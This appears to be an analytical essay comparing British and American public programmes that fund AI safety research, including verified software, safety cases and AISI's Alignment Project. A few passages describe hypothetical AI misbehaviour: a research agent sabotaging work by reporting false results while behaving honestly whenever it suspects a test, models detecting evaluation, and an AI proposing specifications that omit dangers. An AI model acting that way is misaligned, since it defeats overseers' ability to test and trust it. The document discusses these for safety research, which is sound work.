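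Even a low success rate can be useful, because the checker identifies every failed proof. If each attempt has a 27% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 96% of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, since some problems are too hard for a given model regardless of the number of attempts. Still, a wrong proof wastes only computing time, whereas wrong medical advice from a chatbot may go unnoticed.

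*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter by Ammann in SoTA Letters, describes how the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The AI proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. A machine-checked proof is as trustworthy as one written by a person, and this one did not require training a special model.

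For self-contained software with a clear specification, AI has therefore probably removed much of the cost that limited HACMS. The method is harder to apply to large systems with many interacting programs, and ARIA's projects should help show how far it extends.

The zlib theorem also shows that a proof can omit important requirements, however easy it is to produce. A program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy the theorem. The theorem does not cover damaged files that an attacker supplies and the compressor never produced. Engineers can add requirements for both cases, but they first have to notice that the requirements are missing. Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, and doing so at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

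AI can help to write specifications, but the checker does not test whether a specification describes what people want. An unreliable or hostile AI could propose a specification that omits an important danger, then correctly prove that the software satisfies it. Ammann recognises that the gains people get from AI depend partly on whether it remains "reasonably steerable". ARIA is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, as well as tools that find proofs.

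A proof also covers a system only down to the lowest layer that someone has described mathematically. Manufacturers typically specify a processor's behaviour in documents hundreds of pages long, whose ambiguities emerge when two versions of the processor behave differently. ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down through compiled programs to processors, and to verify the proof checkers, since an error in a checker could undermine every proof that relies on it.

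Some attacks do not involve a software fault. A perfectly verified firewall does not help if an engineer gives an attacker the password. ARIA estimates that 60–70% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that rely on methods such as phishing or tampering with suppliers. Verified software also takes time to adopt, so ARIA judges applicants partly on their plans to get it into use.

The physical applications that ARIA postponed also require work that AI does much less to reduce. A firewall's designers can specify exactly which messages it should block. For a power grid, someone still has to collect enough data to estimate how often two stations fail together, and regulators and the public have to agree on how many blackouts to accept.

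## UKRI's autonomy programme and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

Two other British programmes chose their research fields without copying DARPA's way of working. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the country's research councils, began a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's technology department, launched a fund for AI alignment research in 2025. Formal verification was prominent in the UKRI programme, alongside law and psychology. AISI sought research mainly from theoretical computer science, economics, statistics and machine learning.

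### Verification beside law and ethics

UKRI put £33 million into Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). The programme originated in the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* describes it as "community-led" and the result of a competition for big ideas. Researchers therefore had much more say in its scope than they would have had under a DARPA manager.

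The hub at Southampton received £11.7 million, including £4 million for small starter projects. UKRI also planned seven research groups, called nodes, at about £3 million each. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* puts total funding for the nodes at up to £20.5 million over about 42 months from October 2020. UKRI paid 80% of the full cost, so the maximum would have supported about £25.6 million of research. Investigators from any discipline UKRI supports could apply.

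UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* announced six nodes.

| Node | Lead university | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | King's College London | Proving and testing that systems meet their specifications |
| Resilience | York | Coping with disruption while respecting social and legal rules |
| Functionality | Bristol | Machines whose functions change over time |
| Security | Lancaster | Protection against attack |
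| Trust | Heriot-Watt | How people come to trust machines, and when they should |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | Rules and accountability for machines that make decisions |

The trust node combined robotics with cognitive science and psychology, as National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* reported. The £3.2 million governance node covered systems from voice assistants to aircraft autopilots, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020).

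York's node shows how lawyers and philosophers can contribute to verification. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that helps a patient at home. Its first rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the patient asks. The rule may need an exception to protect the patient's privacy if they are undressed. But a very distressed patient may need the curtains open even then, so the privacy exception must also allow for distress.

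Specialists in law and ethics can spot such cases, and once they have written the rules precisely, software can check whether any two conflict. Verification engineers then have a specification that takes account of the people around the machine, which they usually lack. The robot still has to recognise distress itself, because no rule can do that for it.

UKRI said it combined these fields because society would benefit from autonomous systems only if people could trust them. King's College London explains that the systems must work reliably and suit their legal, ethical and social context. British universities had taught formal methods for decades, so an open competition was likely to attract verification researchers whether or not DARPA had funded similar work. This is fairly good evidence that a public funder can end up supporting verification research without a defence programme to copy,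 although many applicants would have known about DARPA's.

### York's method for learned components

The University of York already had a programme on assuring autonomy, which began in January 2018 as a £12 million partnership with the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. Its researchers wanted a way to build a safety case for a component that learns. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set one out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, usually known as AMLAS.

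AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. For a network that detects pedestrians, engineers would work through them as follows:

1. They define the component's role and the conditions in which the car will operate, such as city streets in daylight.
2. They turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the network. If the car needs 25 metres to stop, for example, the network has to detect people well beyond that distance.
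3. They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the network and justify their choices, such as the type of network.
5. They verify it with data that the developers have not seen, and with formal methods where these are feasible.
6. They install it in the car and check that the whole system copes with its errors.

The third stage can reveal faults that an overall score would not show. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test pictures show people in wheelchairs. If a network misses ten of them and nobody else, it is right on 99.9% of the pictures but misses one in five wheelchair users. An engineer following AMLAS has to ask whether the data contain enough wheelchair users to detect this, and whether the requirement should apply to them separately.

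AMLAS does not prescribe how accurate a network must be, and it depends on engineers having already identified the hazards. It is also mainly for components trained on labelled examples before use. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme was more ambitious in this respect, since it aimed to produce assurance cases that a computer could update while a vehicle was moving.

York's programme started five months after DARPA's. The two are similar because DARPA's bidders and York's engineers could both draw on an older method, the Goal Structuring Notation, which is a widely used way of diagramming assurance cases. Tim Kelly developed it in his doctoral research at York in the 1990s.

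### From oil platforms to language models

Safety cases became established in Britain through industrial regulation. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 required this. The nuclear industry already used a similar system. The idea is that operators know their own installations best, so they should have to explain why those installations are safe instead of following a list of rules.

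The Ministry of Defence also adopted the method. Its Defence Standard 00-56 ties each safety case to "a given application in a given environment". The ministry therefore helped spread the method in Britain, though by setting conditions for its suppliers rather than by funding research as DARPA did.

The best-known example of a bad safety case also comes from the ministry. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. People at an AI company that needs a safety case to release a product could make the same mistake.

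AISI took up the method in 2024. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. As in the defence standard, each argument would apply to a particular context, here one of training or deployment. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues then published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. The developer lists ways in which the model could cause harm, devises test tasks to represent them, and shows that the model fails those tasks. This argument no longer holds once models become capable, so AISI also needed a way to argue that a system able to do great harm would not do it.

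Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge and training rewards the winner. The safety case makes four main claims:

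- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

A safety case for the pedestrian detector can rely on labelled pictures, because a person can tell whether each one shows a pedestrian. The company may have no such labels for the agent's research, since the agent may be better at that research than any of the staff. Training through debate is meant to make up for the missing labels.

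Test results are also harder to rely on for the agent, because it could deceive its testers. Suppose it reports 1,000 results in tests and all of them are honest. By the 3/*p* rule, its rate of false results is probably below 0.3%, provided the tests resemble real work. If sabotage required 20 false results in the next 1,000, and false results occurred independently at that rate, the chance of reaching 20 would be less than one in a billion. But an agent that wanted to sabotage the research could behave honestly whenever it suspected a test, then lie about the 20 results that mattered most. Engineers testing a pedestrian detector worry about unusual weather, but not about the detector deceiving them.

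The sketch therefore needs claims about what the agent has learned in training, and safety engineers have no standard method for supporting such claims. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on research not yet done. York's researchers have a different concern about how AI companies use safety cases. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues argue that a safety case should consider the whole system and its social setting together, including issues such as privacy and fairness, even when the system is built on a frontier model.

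### The Alignment Project's research agenda

The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on gaps of this kind. AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The total reached £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the funding for this government-led programme. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several philanthropic funds, UKRI and ARIA.

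UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* organises the agenda as questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The headings include information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probability, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability and benchmark design. No heading mentions control engineering or formal verification. The closest is on guarantees in reinforcement learning, a field that shares much of its mathematics with control theory.

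**Complexity theory** is the study of how much computation a problem requires. AISI wants to know when a weak judge can reliably supervise a stronger system. Suppose one AI gives a false total for a list of 1,048,576 numbers, too many for the judge to add up. An opposing AI asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must also be false, and the opponent points it out. After 20 rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up.

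Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved in *AI safety via debate* that, with ideal players, a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of problems through debate than by checking one system's argument. Real players aren't ideal, and a dishonest system might construct a long argument with a flaw that neither its opponent nor the judge can locate. Part of AISI's agenda is to find forms of debate that prevent this.

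**Game theory** deals with what each player will do given the others' incentives. Suppose a training process checks a fraction *p* of a model's answers, and a false answer earns one extra point if unchecked but loses nine if checked. Lying then gains (1 − *p*) − 9*p* points on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 10%. Using this threshold to predict whether the model will lie assumes that it works out its best strategy and follows it. UK AISI asks whether behavioural economics or another field would predict the behaviour of powerful AI better than calculations that assume perfectly rational players.

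**Learning theory** concerns what a system will do in cases it did not see in training. A classical result considers a learner that chooses among *N* possible rules and makes no mistakes on *m* random examples. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is at most

(ln *N* + 3)/*m*.

A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln *N* is about 11 billion. To guarantee an error rate below 1%, the network would need about 1.1 trillion examples. Networks often generalise well from far fewer, so the classical theory leaves out something important about how they learn. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists several reasons a model could do well in training and still act unsafely, including a change in its inputs, a hostile prompt and a reward that does not match what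 its designers wanted.

**Cognitive science** matters because people act as judges and supply much of the training data. If each judge is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority of 25 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all tend to believe the more confident speaker, adding judges does not help, and training will teach the AI to sound confident. Psychologists can measure such biases and test ways to reduce them.

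### The awards by discipline

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 full proposals and helped applicants improve their plans before outside experts and a moderation board assessed them. It funded 60 projects, about one in 13 applications, across eight countries. The average award was about £450,000.

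The table covers nine of the awards, three that AISI described in its announcement and six that the winners' institutions publicised. Each project appears once, classified by its main method where the announcement makes this clear and otherwise by its leader's field.

| Main discipline | Awards | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and learning theory | 4 | A mathematical model of misalignment; data on human preferences; two projects led by Canadian statisticians |
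| Economics | 2 | Incentives and information around AI systems; design of interactions between people and AI |
| Machine learning | 2 | "Scientist AI"; models' awareness of being tested |
| Physics | 1 | A more predictable way to train models |
| Control engineering | 0 | None |
| Formal verification | 0 | None |

Nine awards are too few to show that the fund supports no control engineering or verification. If 15 of the 60 awards were in those two fields, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The nine are also not a random sample, since AISI chose its three to show the range of the portfolio. But AISI's summary of the 60 projects also mentions neither field, while it lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. By contrast, eight of the first 11 projects under NSF's call for safe learning-enabled systems relied mainly on control,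 verification or stress testing.

The economists study rules and incentives. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are examining what an AI should remember. A company cannot make an employee forget a conversation, but it can erase an AI's memory of one, which gives designers a way to influence behaviour that is new to economics. Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak also won a grant for work on misalignment and trust between people and AI (TSE, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026).

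Ben Van Roy at Stanford is developing a general model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system. He and Ramesh Johari are also working on a project led by John Duchi, which studies what data an agent needs to learn people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The other two awards in this group went to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, whom Amii (2026) lists among four Canadian winners.

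The physics project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, treats training as the movement of an object. Ordinary training resembles a ball rolling downhill until it stops in a valley, and it is hard to predict which one. Their method keeps the ball's energy constant, so it keeps moving, and they can calculate in advance how likely it is to be in each region. They will test whether this lets them steer a large model towards aligned behaviour.

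LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, comes closest to verification. In its "Scientist AI", one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker is also a trained model, and the two communicate in ordinary language. It may therefore make mistakes that a proof checker could not, but it can consider claims that nobody knows how to formalise. The other machine-learning project will pay for five researchers to study whether models can detect that they are being tested, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). Their research bears directly on the weakness in the research agent's safety case.

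### Why AISI chose these fields

AISI said it had written separate questions for each discipline to attract strong researchers from many fields. It emphasised areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a more commercial reason in the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". UKRI had made much the same case for autonomous systems, but its programme had a different mix of disciplines, so the wish for public trust cannot by itself explain AISI's choice of disciplines.

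Some of the project's advisers wanted proof as much as DARPA did. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, told UK AISI that provable guarantees suit problems whose solutions must be "robust to optimization pressure". A model tries a vast number of behaviours in training, which will tend to find any weakness in the supervision that earns a reward. Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, who helped invent the interactive proofs on which debate is modelled, made a similar point about deliberate attacks. Both come from theoretical computer science, where a proof usually concerns a procedure and its assumptions rather than a particular vehicle and its surroundings.

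The staff's interests probably shaped the agenda most. AISI says in its agenda that some topics have more detail largely because its team or collaborators had already worked on them. Irving had helped invent AI debate at OpenAI in 2018 and had co-written *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments with human judges. Complexity theory and cognitive science were therefore part of his research programme years before he joined the government. This is more direct evidence of the agenda's origins than any resemblance to DARPA's programmes.

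AISI may also have left formal verification out of the project because ARIA, one of the project's backers, was already funding it.

Irving and others have since left to found a non-profit, Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that applies learning theory to alignment. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), they argue that the AI companies' mostly empirical research is unlikely to show in advance that superintelligent AI will be safe. They want to prove that methods such as debate make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if training is long enough and uses enough data. They do not expect to prove this for neural networks themselves, and such a theorem need not specify how much training is enough. They hope experiments will show how closely real training follows the theory.

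Resolution wants to raise $100–150 million at first, several times what the Alignment Project awarded. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants for that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

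## How far the defence programmes shaped the public ones

DARPA's influence on civilian AI safety funding is easiest to document at ARIA, where two successive programme directors cited HACMS when they turned to verified software. Some of the same people and ideas appear at both DARPA and NSF, but the evidence of a connection is circumstantial. UKRI and AISI chose their fields in ways that have no obvious link to DARPA.

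| Programme | Definition of safety | Evidence demanded | Main disciplines | Documented link to DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (DARPA, 2012) | Software works correctly and has suitable safety and security properties | Proofs about code; attacks by a red team | Formal verification, computer security | DARPA programme |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA, 2017) | A learning system stays safe and correct as it and its surroundings change | Proofs, simulation, monitors and an assurance case that updates | Control, formal verification, avionics | DARPA programme |
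| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (UKRI, 2020) | Systems work reliably and suit their legal, ethical and social context | No single standard | Verification, robotics, law, psychology | None found |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF, 2023) | No undesirable behaviour in use, including skilful pursuit of the wrong goal | A precise claim about the whole system, backed by analysis and by experiment or proof | Control, cyber-physical systems, formal verification | DARPA speaker and DARPA-funded organiser at an NSF workshop before the call |
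| Safeguarded AI, original plan (ARIA, 2024) | The chance of a specified harm stays below a limit | A certificate that a verified program can check | Category theory, verification, machine learning | Director compared it with HACMS |
| Safeguarded AI, revised plan (ARIA, 2026) | Software, hardware or a control system meets its specification | Machine-checked proofs; attacks by a red team | Formal verification, software engineering, security | Thesis cites HACMS, whose founder now runs ARIA |
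| Alignment Project (AISI, 2025) | Advanced AI that could do great harm does not do it | Theorems or experiments, depending on the field | Theoretical computer science, statistics, economics, machine learning | None found |

Most of the similarities are too general to show influence, since any safety engineer might ask for a precise claim and the conditions under which it holds. ARIA's revised plan shares a more distinctive feature with HACMS, which combined proofs with a red team that attended design meetings. ARIA's red team can also watch the development of the software it will attack. Ammann mentions that the verified parts of HACMS survived sustained red-teaming. Red teams are common in security, so ARIA might have added one anyway, but HACMS is the most likely model.

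### People who worked on both sides

Kathleen Fisher has the most prominent career of this kind. According to DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher*, she was a programme manager from 2011 to 2014, returned in October 2021 as deputy director of the Information Innovation Office, and became its director in May 2022. She was therefore not at DARPA when Neema launched Assured Autonomy. Her two periods at the agency connect her with HACMS and with the NSF workshop of September 2022, where she gave a keynote. According to SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher*, she also directed a cybersecurity initiative at RAND.

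Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. ARIA chose her from 314 applicants, including veterans of DARPA-style agencies around the world. It emphasised that she had overseen more than 50 programmes and more than 20 programme managers, work similar to the job at ARIA. The appointment is good evidence that ARIA values DARPA's way of managing research, but weaker evidence of why it funds formal verification, because Dalrymple had proposed the verified firewall before Fisher arrived. Any influence she has on ARIA's choice of fields should be clearer in programmes that begin under her.

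Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley is a less conspicuous link between DARPA and ARIA. He helped to develop VerifAI and test TaxiNet with funding from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. He later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and Ammann, ARIA's first two directors of Safeguarded AI, and with Russell and others. NSF and Toyota also funded the TaxiNet research, so DARPA can't take sole credit for what he brought to the collaboration.

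Seshia also spoke at the NSF-supported workshop on "provably safe and beneficial" AI. *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* (2022), a page from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, dates it to 7–9 October 2022, over four months before NSF's call. Stuart Russell introduced AI safety, Seshia introduced formal methods, and other speakers covered probabilistic programming and policy. NSF was to use reports from this workshop and a related one on ethical design to decide whether to fund a programme of up to $40 million. The programme NSF announced the following February was half that size and came from its computing directorate, so it may not have been the one the workshop was meant to inform. Still, the workshop shows that AI safety researchers were bringing formal methods to NSF directly.

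NSF's other workshop that autumn had closer ties to DARPA. Staff at Vanderbilt coordinated it, and Taylor Johnson, one of its three co-chairs, had worked on the underwater vehicle for Assured Autonomy. CPS-VO's *Program Co-Chairs* lists DARPA and NSF among his funders. A second co-chair, Jerry Zhu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, belonged to a group that advises DARPA on information technology. But NSF (2022) sought researchers in machine learning, programming languages and safety as well as verification specialists, and the third co-chair, Kate Saenko, studied bias in datasets.

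Pavithra Prabhakar set out NSF's goals at that workshop and helped to run the later call. Like many DARPA managers, she was on leave from a professorship, in her case at Kansas State University. The workshop report by Alur and colleagues cites a survey of verification for vision-based autonomous systems that she wrote with Seshia and others. She therefore worked in the same field as some of DARPA's contractors and probably didn't need DARPA to tell her about it.

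### How many NSF grant-holders had DARPA money?

Comparing universities gives a rough measure of the overlap. DARPA's account of the first phase of Assured Autonomy names Berkeley, Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania. Of the 11 projects in NSF's list of first-round awards, three involve Pennsylvania or Berkeley, including one that involves both, and none involves Vanderbilt.

The partners of Collins and Galois include six more universities: Stanford, Minnesota, Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin. None of them appears in NSF's list either. Only two of the nine universities are therefore among the 15 institutions that NSF funded in the first round.

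This count is of universities. DARPA did not name the investigators, so the count does not confirm that any individual grant-holder had earlier DARPA assurance funding. Pennsylvania and Berkeley are large, strong universities that might have won grants anyway. The count could also be too low, because a student whom DARPA paid at Vanderbilt in 2019 could have been a professor elsewhere by 2023, and because it leaves out HACMS, DARPA's other programmes and NSF's second round. A proper count would match each investigator's name against DARPA contracts and the funding acknowledgements in their papers.

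NSF's rules also affected the overlap. Each investigator could join only one proposal per deadline and hold no more than two awards over the life of the programme, so a few professors with DARPA experience could not have dominated the results. Universities faced no such limit, and members of the GRASP Lab, Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, won two of the 11 awards, according to the lab.

Besides Johnson, the participants in the 2025 workshop included Claire Tomlin, who co-wrote the research on the eyes-closed safety kernel, and an employee of Galois. The list includes guests as well as grant-holders, so it shows that the two communities meet but not how many people received both kinds of funding.

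### DARPA as the builder of a research community

The best case for DARPA's influence is that funders can support only the researchers who exist, and DARPA may have kept many of them in work. This would not require anyone at a civilian agency to have read a DARPA document. DARPA spent about $33 million on Assured Autonomy in the programme's first two financial years, more than NSF offered for both of its rounds. In the presentation *Influencing DARPA*, Fisher (2019) listed building communities among the agency's aims and compared managing a programme to running a laboratory with ten of the world's best research groups as "your graduate students".

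DARPA also left behind tools and test problems that other researchers could use. Some later tried their verification methods on TaxiNet, for example, and Johnson helps to organise an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. A laboratory with a working tool and a standard test problem has a much better chance of writing a convincing proposal than one starting from nothing.

If this is the main explanation, teams from DARPA's programmes should be prominent among the winners of later grants. The overlap in three of 11 projects gives the explanation some support, but not much without knowing how many such teams applied. NSF's aims count slightly against it. In 2023 NSF still wanted to "create a community of researchers" who would both build safe learning systems and reason rigorously about them. Its officials evidently thought the existing community was too small or too divided.

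The explanation fits ARIA's revised plan better. By 2026 ARIA could point to HACMS instead of arguing that verified software was possible. But seL4 and CompCert existed before HACMS. DARPA's main contribution was to extend the method to whole vehicles and test it in public, which probably made it easier for a later funder to take the risk.

### A common inheritance from aviation and control

Civilian funders could also have found nearly all of these methods in older engineering research. Simplex and York's notation for assurance cases both date from the 1990s. Dalrymple took barrier certificates from a control engineering journal, and the later version of Simplex that he cited appeared at a NASA symposium on formal methods. His plan would look much the same if DARPA's programme on learned components had never existed.

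On this account, funders with no particular connection to DARPA should arrive at similar methods and explain their choices by referring to older industries. Both happened. UKRI's open competition produced a large project on verification, and Dalrymple compared his aims with nuclear power and passenger aviation. GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reported that NSF wanted to bring civil engineering's culture of safety to software. This is some of the most direct evidence about the agency's thinking, and it refers to civil engineering rather than defence.

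DARPA itself relies on the academic community for ideas. According to Fisher's presentation, the advisory group Zhu belonged to had 30 members from universities and industry. It ran eight to ten workshops a year, each with 15 to 35 outside experts. If a professor suggests the same idea at one of these workshops and at an NSF event, the two agencies' programmes will look alike even though neither copied the other.

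A page about a Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop in Berkeley says that the scientists who developed the approach had "independently converged" on it. That supports the idea of a common inheritance, but it is the organisers' own description, and at least one of the scientists, Seshia, had worked on Assured Autonomy. Even researchers who reach a conclusion separately may have spent years reading one another's papers.

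Defence funders had supported the work on Simplex, so the older engineering research was not purely civilian either. Dalrymple's reference list shows which papers he used but not who funded the research in them. The older research therefore reduces the credit due to DARPA's recent programmes more than the credit due to military funding in general.

Inheritance from the defence programmes cannot explain AISI. Its staff knew the engineering tradition well enough to adopt safety cases from it, but they looked for researchers mainly in other fields.

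### The people who made the choices

AISI's agenda is easier to explain by who led it, since it reflects Irving's earlier research. Similarly, Dalrymple's interest in category theory gave ARIA's programme a feature it would not have taken from DARPA or aviation. If individual leaders determine what programmes contain, a programme should reflect its leader's earlier work, and its fields should change when the leader is replaced or changes their mind.

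ARIA and AISI come close to a natural experiment. Both are British public bodies that began funding research on advanced AI within about 18 months of each other, and ARIA helped fund the Alignment Project. They had access to the same universities and engineering literature, and to DARPA's example. But they chose very different fields, which is hard to explain without considering their staff's interests. A wish to avoid duplicating ARIA's work would explain why AISI left out verification, but not why it chose economics and complexity theory.

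ARIA's change of course in 2025 also fits this pattern. When Dalrymple changed his mind about what was worth funding, the same programme began funding different fields. In ARIA's interview, he said he appreciated that the agency would "back Programme Directors to steer into new directions before the picture is complete". ARIA took this freedom from DARPA, where, in Fisher's account, a manager may have joined to pursue a particular idea. Because ARIA copied a system in which programmes depend on individuals, its programmes were less likely to resemble DARPA's.

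Philanthropists had less control over which fields were funded. Open Philanthropy probably added some topics to NSF's call, but most of the winners came from control and verification. AISI also had philanthropic backers, and its fund supports a quite different set of disciplines. A partner can add a topic to a call, but applicants and reviewers decide how much research on it follows. NSF's programme also had four officers and outside peer review, so no single person could determine its direction as one could at ARIA.

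This explanation leaves out where the people in charge got their ideas. Dalrymple cited HACMS when he proposed the verified firewall, so his choice shows DARPA's influence as well as a director's freedom. Both explanations are needed for ARIA's revised plan, but older engineering and Dalrymple's own mathematical interests account for most of the original plan's content. At NSF, the older research field seems to have mattered most, with some help from DARPA's money and a few additions from philanthropy.

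### Ready to start, but mostly on robots

NSF benefited from these research groups' readiness, whoever had supported them. It published its call on 27 February 2023 and set the first deadline for 26 May, 88 days later. Larger projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. A team that already had a robot, a simulator and a way to define safe behaviour could meet that deadline much more easily than one that had to assemble them.

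Several winners were in this position. Tucker notes that one of Hovakimyan's partners had been a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory. Besides their walking robot, Matni and Pappas hoped to test drones with an outdoor motion-tracking system on the University of Pennsylvania's campus. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, who won in the second round, planned to use a miniature city with robotic cars and a virtual-reality driving simulator. According to the Potomac Officers Club, Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for intelligent systems, was pleased with the response and cited "some really fantastic proposals".

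Matni told Mallon that people were already using versions of his approach "ad hoc all over the place" and that the grant was a chance to make it systematic. He did not mention DARPA, but university publicity rarely covers a project's intellectual history, so the omission is only weak evidence that DARPA was unimportant to him.

The same call may have discouraged people who studied general-purpose models. NSF returned a proposal without review if it lacked any of four sections, which covered the system's components, the rationale for its safety, a safety plan and validation. A vehicle fits this format more easily than a chatbot, which has no ready-made list of hazards like the one in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, which lists collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians.

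NSF did not intend to exclude researchers who studied chatbots, and it left the meaning of safety open. Matni used this freedom to interpret "end-to-end" in his own way. He said that many people would apply the term to the whole system rather than its parts, but he applied it to the whole process of designing and deploying a system. A language-model researcher could have reinterpreted the term just as inventively, although this is easier with a term from one's own field.

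In the first round, NSF funded seven projects on physical systems and two on generative AI. Figures for the rejected proposals are needed to tell whether the wording discouraged proposals on generative AI or the reviewers preferred physical systems. If NSF received 70 proposals on physical systems and 20 on generative AI, reviewers with no preference could have produced this result by funding a tenth of each. If it received 45 of each, about 16% of the proposals on physical systems succeeded, against about 4% of those on generative AI, and the reviewers' preferences would need explaining.

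AISI's experience suggests that wording matters, since its separate questions for each discipline drew winning proposals from economists, statisticians and physicists. The comparison isn't entirely fair to NSF, because AISI opened its fund more than two years later, when far more academics had used language models and had ideas about how to study them.
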